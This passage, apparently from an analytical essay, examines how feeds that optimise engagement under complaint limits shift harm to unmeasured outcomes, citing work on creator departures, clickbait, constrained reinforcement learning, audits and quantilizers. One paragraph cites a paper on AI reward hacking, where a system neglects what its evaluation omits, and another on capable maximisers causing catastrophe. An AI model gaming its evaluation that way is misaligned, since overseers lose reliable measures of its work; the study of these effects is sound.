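Creators may leave too. In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures*, Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example with six users and two creators, each of whom needs at least three viewers to stay. Two users like only creator 1 and three like only creator 2, and each of these five gets a value of 1 from the creator they like. The sixth user gets 0.5 from creator 1 and 0.87 from creator 2.

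If the platform gives every user their favourite creator, total engagement starts at 5.87. But creator 1 has only two viewers and leaves, then those two users leave too, and engagement settles at 3.87. Sending the sixth user to creator 1 instead would have kept everyone on the platform, with engagement at 5.5.

A complaint limit can set off the same collapse. Suppose the platform starts with the plan that keeps everyone, and the only complaints come from the sixth user and are about creator 1. If the limit is strict enough, the platform has to move that user to creator 2. Creator 1 and two contented users then leave. Complaints fall to zero, and engagement falls by 30%.

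Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that giving every user their favourite creator can be arbitrarily bad in the long run. When both users and creators can leave, finding the best plan is NP-hard, and so is getting within any fixed fraction of it. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies the easier case where only creators leave. Its remedy is to add a constraint that any creator the system recommends must get enough viewers to stay. In one example with six users, this raises total value from about 8 to about 10 per period, and no user loses more than a tiny amount. A company could add such minimums to a complaint-limited feed, but it would sometimes have to keep showing a creator who draws complaints.

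Creators who stay on the platform adapt to what the feed rewards. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who can attract engagement through quality, which users like, or through tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort but which users dislike. Users ignore anything that would leave them worse off. Ranking by engagement can still leave users worse off than recommending at random from the items they would accept. In the model, quality and tricks tend to go together, because a creator who adds more tricks needs more quality to keep users from turning away. The researchers also found this pattern in Twitter data.

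Immorlica and colleagues show that average content quality can fall when tricks such as clickbait become harder to use. A complaint limit that punishes clickbait could have this effect, reducing creators' effort as well as their use of tricks.

A limit can also draw effort away from things it doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model of employees with several tasks to show that an AI system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation omits. The model also applies to a creator who divides effort among attracting clicks, avoiding complaints and getting facts right. Suppose the creator values all three equally, half of their motivation comes from the feed, and the quality of each task is the square root of the effort spent on it.

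| What the feed rewards | Effort on clicks | Effort on avoiding complaints | Effort on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Clicks and few complaints | 44% | 44% | 11% |

Creators put a third less effort into accuracy once the feed also rewards them for avoiding complaints. The sum of the three qualities still rises by 2%, so users gain if they value the three equally, but lose if they value accuracy much more than the other two.

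Creators also respond to the platform's predictions, which can differ from what users want. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), creators adjust their content to fit the platform's estimate of each user's tastes, but how much users benefit depends on their true tastes. With a complaint limit, creators would similarly learn to avoid whatever the complaint model detects.

Generated content makes all of this easier. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) points out that creators who use AI tools can benefit from other people's work and put in less effort. In a simulation in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), creators avoided making content by hand unless the platform paid them to, and the whole platform appeared to fill with generated content. As new models trained on that content, their output grew less varied.

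When content is easy to generate, an item like B's third one is also easier to find. Suppose one post in a thousand is engaging, draws few complaints and does a lot of unreported harm. A hundred posts on a topic would have about a 10% chance of including such a post, while 10,000 generated posts would include about ten. A creator who generates many versions and keeps the ones that do best under the feed's rules will tend to find these posts, even without intending harm.

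### Planning for later effects

One reply is that the system should plan ahead. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that maximise total reward over time, and constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on other totals. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a version deployed at Kuaishou that maximises watch time over a whole session, with minimums for responses such as likes, follows and shares.

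Cai and colleagues found the usual approach, with a multiplier for each constraint, hard to use because finding several multipliers takes many slow training runs. Likes and follows are also so rare that watch time dominates when one model predicts all the responses together. They instead trained a separate policy for each secondary response, then trained the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to those policies. In live tests, this improved both watch time and interactions compared with other methods.

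But staying close to a policy that earns many likes doesn't guarantee a minimum number of likes. The model also ends when the user closes the app, so it can't account for tastes that change over months. *CALMRec* (2026) describes a system with a longer horizon. It chooses the weights on different responses subject to constraints on delayed satisfaction, diversity and negative feedback, and penalises high estimates of future value that past data don't support.

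A system that plans over a longer horizon can meet a complaint limit by driving users away. Suppose a user brings 0.2 engagement and 0.05 expected complaints per visit. If the penalty per complaint is above 4, each visit has a negative score, so the system does better if this user never returns. The basic model can't do this, because it takes each visit as given. A company could prevent it by limiting complaints per visit instead of in total, or by counting each departure as a loss.

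### What other safeguards add

The most direct defence of a complaint limit is that a company can add more limits. If surveys revealed the harm from item 3, the company could cap that harm at 0.02. B would then see item 3 on 20% of visits, item 2 on 60% and item 1 on 20%. Expected complaints would stay at 0.030, and engagement would fall only from 0.542 to 0.530. Maintaining many limits is also practical. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that automatically finds the smallest changes in settings needed to keep secondary measures above their minimums, and retrains as users and the product change. Extra limits restrict the harms they cover, but they can move harm towards things that nobody measures, as the complaint limit did.

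Survey audits can find some of that harm. They would easily detect the example's rise from zero to 0.08, but smaller changes need far more answers. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes roughly 30,000 answers from each of two groups. No survey can detect harm that people haven't noticed. An audit is most useful if the company keeps its questions out of the ranking score, because a measure that the feed optimises is no longer an independent check. Audits also have to keep pace with the feed, which is the condition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy. An annual survey would be too slow for a feed that changes every week.

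Staying near a known plan can limit harm that nobody has identified. The squared term that Basu and colleagues use does this to some extent. With γ at 0.05 and an existing plan that always shows item 1, B would see item 3 on 60% of visits instead of 80%, and unreported harm would be 0.06 instead of 0.08. But this is partly luck, because the squared term spreads the change across items 2 and 3 and would do the same if item 2 were the harmful one.

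A cap on how often the new plan can differ from the old one gives a firmer guarantee. If B's feed can change on at most 20% of visits, and no item adds more than 0.10 harm, then unreported harm can rise by at most 0.02, whichever item causes it. The cap also restricts how far complaints can be reduced. With the same cap on A's feed, expected complaints can't fall below about 0.042, so a limit of 0.030 would be infeasible. Staying close to the old plan also preserves any harm it was already causing. If each month's plan becomes the next month's baseline, the feed can still change completely within a year.

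The last safeguard is to stop short of the optimum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable system that maximises an imperfect objective will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. A system with an imperfect objective can still improve on the present if its capabilities are sufficiently constrained.

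How hard to optimise an objective depends on the errors in it. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising harder keeps helping if very good options are more common than very large errors. If large errors are more common, the highest-scoring options mostly score well because of errors, so optimising harder stops helping and can eventually do harm.

Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate posts, and the one with the highest score does serious unreported harm. A feed that maximises its score shows that post on every visit, while one that chooses at random from the top 100 shows it on 1% of visits, and the company doesn't need to know which post is harmful. However, users get less engaging posts on average. The protection also depends on harmful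 posts being rare near the top. If creators learn what scores well and generate 50 harmful posts that reach the top 100, the feed will show one of them on half of all visits.
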